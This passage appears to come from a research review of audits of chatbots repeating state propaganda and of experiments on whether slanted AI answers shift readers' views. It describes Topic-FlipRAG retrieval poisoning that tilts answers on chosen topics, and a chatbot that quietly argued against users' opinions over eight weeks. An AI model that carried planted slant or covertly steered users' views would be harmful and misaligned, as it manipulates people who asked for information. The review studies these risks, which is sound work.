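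In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. The chatbots and summaries cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

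The audit *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to typical users, citing Russian state-affiliated sources each time. In earlier NewsGuard audits, Claude had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts. The apparent rise could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for 3 in 20 is about 3% to 38%.

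| Audit | Subject | Answers | Failed on a false claim | Cited sources of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 claims spread by the Pravda network | 450 | 34% | 12% (Pravda articles) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | 416 | 5% | 8% (Pravda sites) |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine | 300 | Not measured | 18% (Russian state-attributed) |
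| Marchl and colleagues, typical users | 10 pro-Kremlin claims, Claude only | 20 | 15% | At least 15% (Russian state-affiliated) |
| NPR, chatbots only | 15 claims spread by Russia, China or Iran | 180 | About 25% | Similar to search engines |

The percentages do not form a trend, because the questions, chatbots and scoring rules all changed. NPR, for example, counted muddled answers as failures. The definition of a suspect source affects the percentages just as much. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts.

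### False claims and slant

The audits by NewsGuard, NPR, and Alyukov and colleagues all started from already debunked claims, and Germain's hot dog experiment also involved a false claim. These cases are therefore closer to ordinary misinformation than to covert bias.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue came closer to measuring slant by asking chatbots open questions, such as what the main obstacles to peace are, but it counted the sources cited and did not score the answers' stance. An answer can cite Russia's foreign ministry to explain Russia's position without adopting it. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026) summarises a German study in which chatbots cited manipulated content from a Russian network as legitimate news. Those citations also do not by themselves show that the answers adopted the sources' stance.

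The clearest evidence of a political slant in commercial models comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and they link the difference to state-controlled media in the training data. Tone can shift this way without any false claim in the answer, but the influence came through training rather than retrieved passages. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, as co-author Solomon Messing notes, though newer models have memorised even more phrases from state media.

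None of these cases shows covert bias in the strict sense, which would require evidence that someone planted accurate, unobtrusive passages, that a public chatbot retrieved them, and that its answers shifted as a result. The Pravda network only partly meets the first condition, because much of what auditors found in it was false. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that covert bias is rare, because an audit that starts from a list of known falsehoods cannot detect a campaign that avoids those falsehoods.

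### What outside audits cannot establish

A link to a page does not prove that the page shaped the answer. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries, NPR reports. A page can also influence an answer that doesn't link to it, because the model may have learned the same claim in training. DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models, contains Pravda pages.

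Correlations are also hard to interpret. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model. But when few reliable outlets have covered a claim, the search results are likely to contain more state media and less material for a rebuttal, so the pattern would appear even if the state-aligned pages had no effect on the answer.

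Chatbots also change without notice. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days before the midterms. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Three changes to the services shifted the ratings, with little or no trace in the interface. For example, on six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cut-off as August 2026 instead of January, and its ratings changed on exactly those days. An auditor who had not asked about the cut-off would have seen political judgments change for no apparent reason, as they might if someone had planted passages.

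Maristany de las Casas concedes that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. Outsiders usually cannot see which pages a system retrieved but did not cite, how it ranked the retrieved pages, or what instructions the model received with them. They can feed copies of the cited pages to a similar model, but that model may respond differently. The direct test is to ask the same system the same questions with the suspect pages removed, but only the company that runs a commercial chatbot can do that.

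## Experiments on whether slanted answers change people's views

Few researchers have tested whether answers slanted by planted passages change readers' views. Larger experiments have tested related kinds of influence, including biased search rankings, one-sided AI summaries and chatbots instructed to persuade.

### The Topic-FlipRAG user study

Gong and colleagues divided 54 college students into two groups of 27 and gave them a simple question-answering service. The service searched a clean corpus for one group and, for the other, a corpus containing Topic-FlipRAG documents, which pushed answers in favour of vegetarianism and against colonising space. The students, who did not know the study's purpose, went through three rounds of questions on each topic. They then rated their own stance on a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

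| Question | Direction of the attack | Clean group | Poisoned group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | In favour | 0.45 | 0.61 | +0.16 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

One step on a seven-point scale equals 0.17 after rescaling, so the groups differed by about one step on each question.

Gong and colleagues call these shifts significant but report no significance test or confidence interval. They don't mention measuring the students' views beforehand or assigning students to groups at random, so the groups may have disagreed from the start. They also don't mention contacting the students again later.

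Chance is another possible explanation. If the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for the vegetarianism result would run from about 0.02 to 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval would just include zero.

A group that simply tended to agree with everything would have scored higher on both questions, but the two differences point in opposite directions. Still, a group with more environmentalists might well have been keener on vegetarianism and less keen on space colonies without any attack. The study is reasonable evidence that slanted answers can affect what people say straight afterwards. It is too small and too thinly reported to show how large the effect is, and it does not show whether the effect lasts.

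### Biased rankings and one-sided summaries

Researchers began studying a similar question about search engines roughly a decade earlier. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but for some people the search engine listed the pages favouring one candidate first. Among those who got no warning about the bias, the number choosing the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%.

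That percentage is easy to misread because it is relative to the number of people who chose the candidate before searching. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same kind of measure with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion on the topic they searched. Biased rankings raised support for the favoured view by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, the number who supported the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, or about 13 percentage points.

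The effect may also grow with repeated exposure. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, the increase was 14.3% after one biased search and 22.6% after three. Direct answers can have a similar influence. *The Answer Bot Effect* (2022) reports shifts of up to 38.6% from biased answer boxes and more than 40% from a single exchange with a simulated voice assistant. The participants chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, a contest the researchers picked so that participants would be undecided. People with settled views would probably move less.

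These experiments don't show whether people were swayed by the order of the pages or by reading more pages on one side. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate the two by showing 364 people with mild opinions ten results that were balanced overall. The order of the results had no detectable effect on how much people's attitudes changed. Attitude change did correlate with the share of supportive pages among those they clicked on (r = 0.34). This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the analysis was exploratory and people chose their own pages, but it suggests that the mix of material people read matters more than its order. An AI answer largely fixes that mix for its readers, unless they open other sources.

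Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large test of a slanted AI answer in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

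People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the subject 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries contained only information already on the page, so selecting which information to include was enough to shift attitudes, even when the opposing information was visible.

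Summaries of harms also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Xu and colleagues measured views only once, immediately after people saw the page. They also had to correct factual errors for some participants afterwards, so the experiment did not test only text that was true but one-sided.

### Chatbots told to persuade

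Much larger experiments have studied chatbots instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Four versions of leading commercial models moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

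In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with AI about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. A few rounds of dialogue changed candidate preferences by more than political advertising typically does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too.

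A model told to promote a view can tailor its arguments to the person and answer objections. A RAG system with planted passages has no such instruction and merely repeats the slant of its sources. It gives the same slant to people who already agree, and a follow-up question may trigger a new search that retrieves passages from the other side. However, its users have asked for information and have no particular reason to expect advocacy.

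Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A single piece of text can therefore have much of the effect of a conversation, although the text in these studies was written to persuade.

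Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy in the British experiments. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. One-sided passages also supply facts, so a model that reports them faithfully could persuade people without being told to. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so the results don't show that accurate facts alone would work as well.

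### Occasional slant in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In other experiments, researchers choose the topic and make sure people discuss it. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

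The quiet arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The quiet version brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Even among those who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, which was probably too few to persuade many people.

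Planted passages, by contrast, affect answers only when someone asks about the subject, but they can then slant the whole answer. Velez and colleagues say that drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than those they found.

An earlier test on the same platform is closer to that situation. Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it either positively or in a balanced way. Those given the positive version became 0.168 standard deviations more favourable towards social media than those given the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. The slant came from an instruction, not from retrieved text, but this is some of the best available evidence that a slanted discussion can have a lasting effect compared with a balanced one.

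The table gives the main results as a percentage of the full range of each rating scale. The comparison is rough because the topics, participants and scales differed.

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 54 | Three rounds of slanted answers per topic | 16–17% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, four commercial model versions | Part of 76,977 | One persuasive conversation | 9–12% |
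| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | 1,406 | One persuasive conversation | 12% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | One slanted summary | About 8% |
| Velez and colleagues, quiet persuasion | 2,566 | Brief arguments over eight weeks | 1% |

The Topic-FlipRAG study was by far the smallest, but it found the largest shift in views, larger than those produced by leading models that were trying to persuade. It most likely overestimates the effect, either by chance or because the groups differed beforehand.

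### What warnings do

People may resist a slant if they know about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued against that view in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

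| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Bias against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

A fourth group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, but this warning had no detectable effect. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that a warning works by giving people something specific to resist.

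In search experiments by Epstein and colleagues, a banner naming the candidate whom the rankings favoured reduced the shift in votes from 39.0% to 22.1%. Labelling each result as well reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect entirely.

Covert bias comes with no such warning, so the results for unwarned people are the better guide to its effects. A system could warn users which way an answer leans only if it had already detected the lean, and a general disclaimer may do little. Warnings also have a drawback. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the same chatbot, which was instructed to be truthful. The warnings therefore made people more resistant to arguments that most economists would accept.

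Noticing the bias on their own doesn't necessarily protect users. In the search experiments, people who noticed it shifted their views less than others if they had seen an alert, but more if they had not, perhaps because those who read the most one-sided pages were more likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded. Users rated the quiet chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version, but by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

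### How large a lean changes a reader's mind

No one has established how much an answer's polarization or stance score must shift to change a reader's mind. Studies of planted passages mostly score the answers, while persuasion experiments measure people's views. To connect the two, researchers would have to give people answers with a range of known scores and measure their views before reading, immediately after and some weeks later.

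At the highest dose of favourable passages, Yang and colleagues raised Claude's stance score by 0.33, about a third of a step per answer. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each step moves a reader by 8 points out of 100, about the effect of a one-sided summary in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The average reader would then move by about 2.6 points. In the simplest case, two-thirds of readers would see no change in the answer's stance, and the rest would see a one-step change and move by 8 points.

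This calculation assumes that a result about health topics also applies to political controversies, and that assumption could easily be wrong. No similar calculation is possible for the polarization score, because no experiment has linked it to readers' opinions.

There may not be a single threshold, because the same slant could change one reader's view but not another's. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the subject and on people who trusted AI more.
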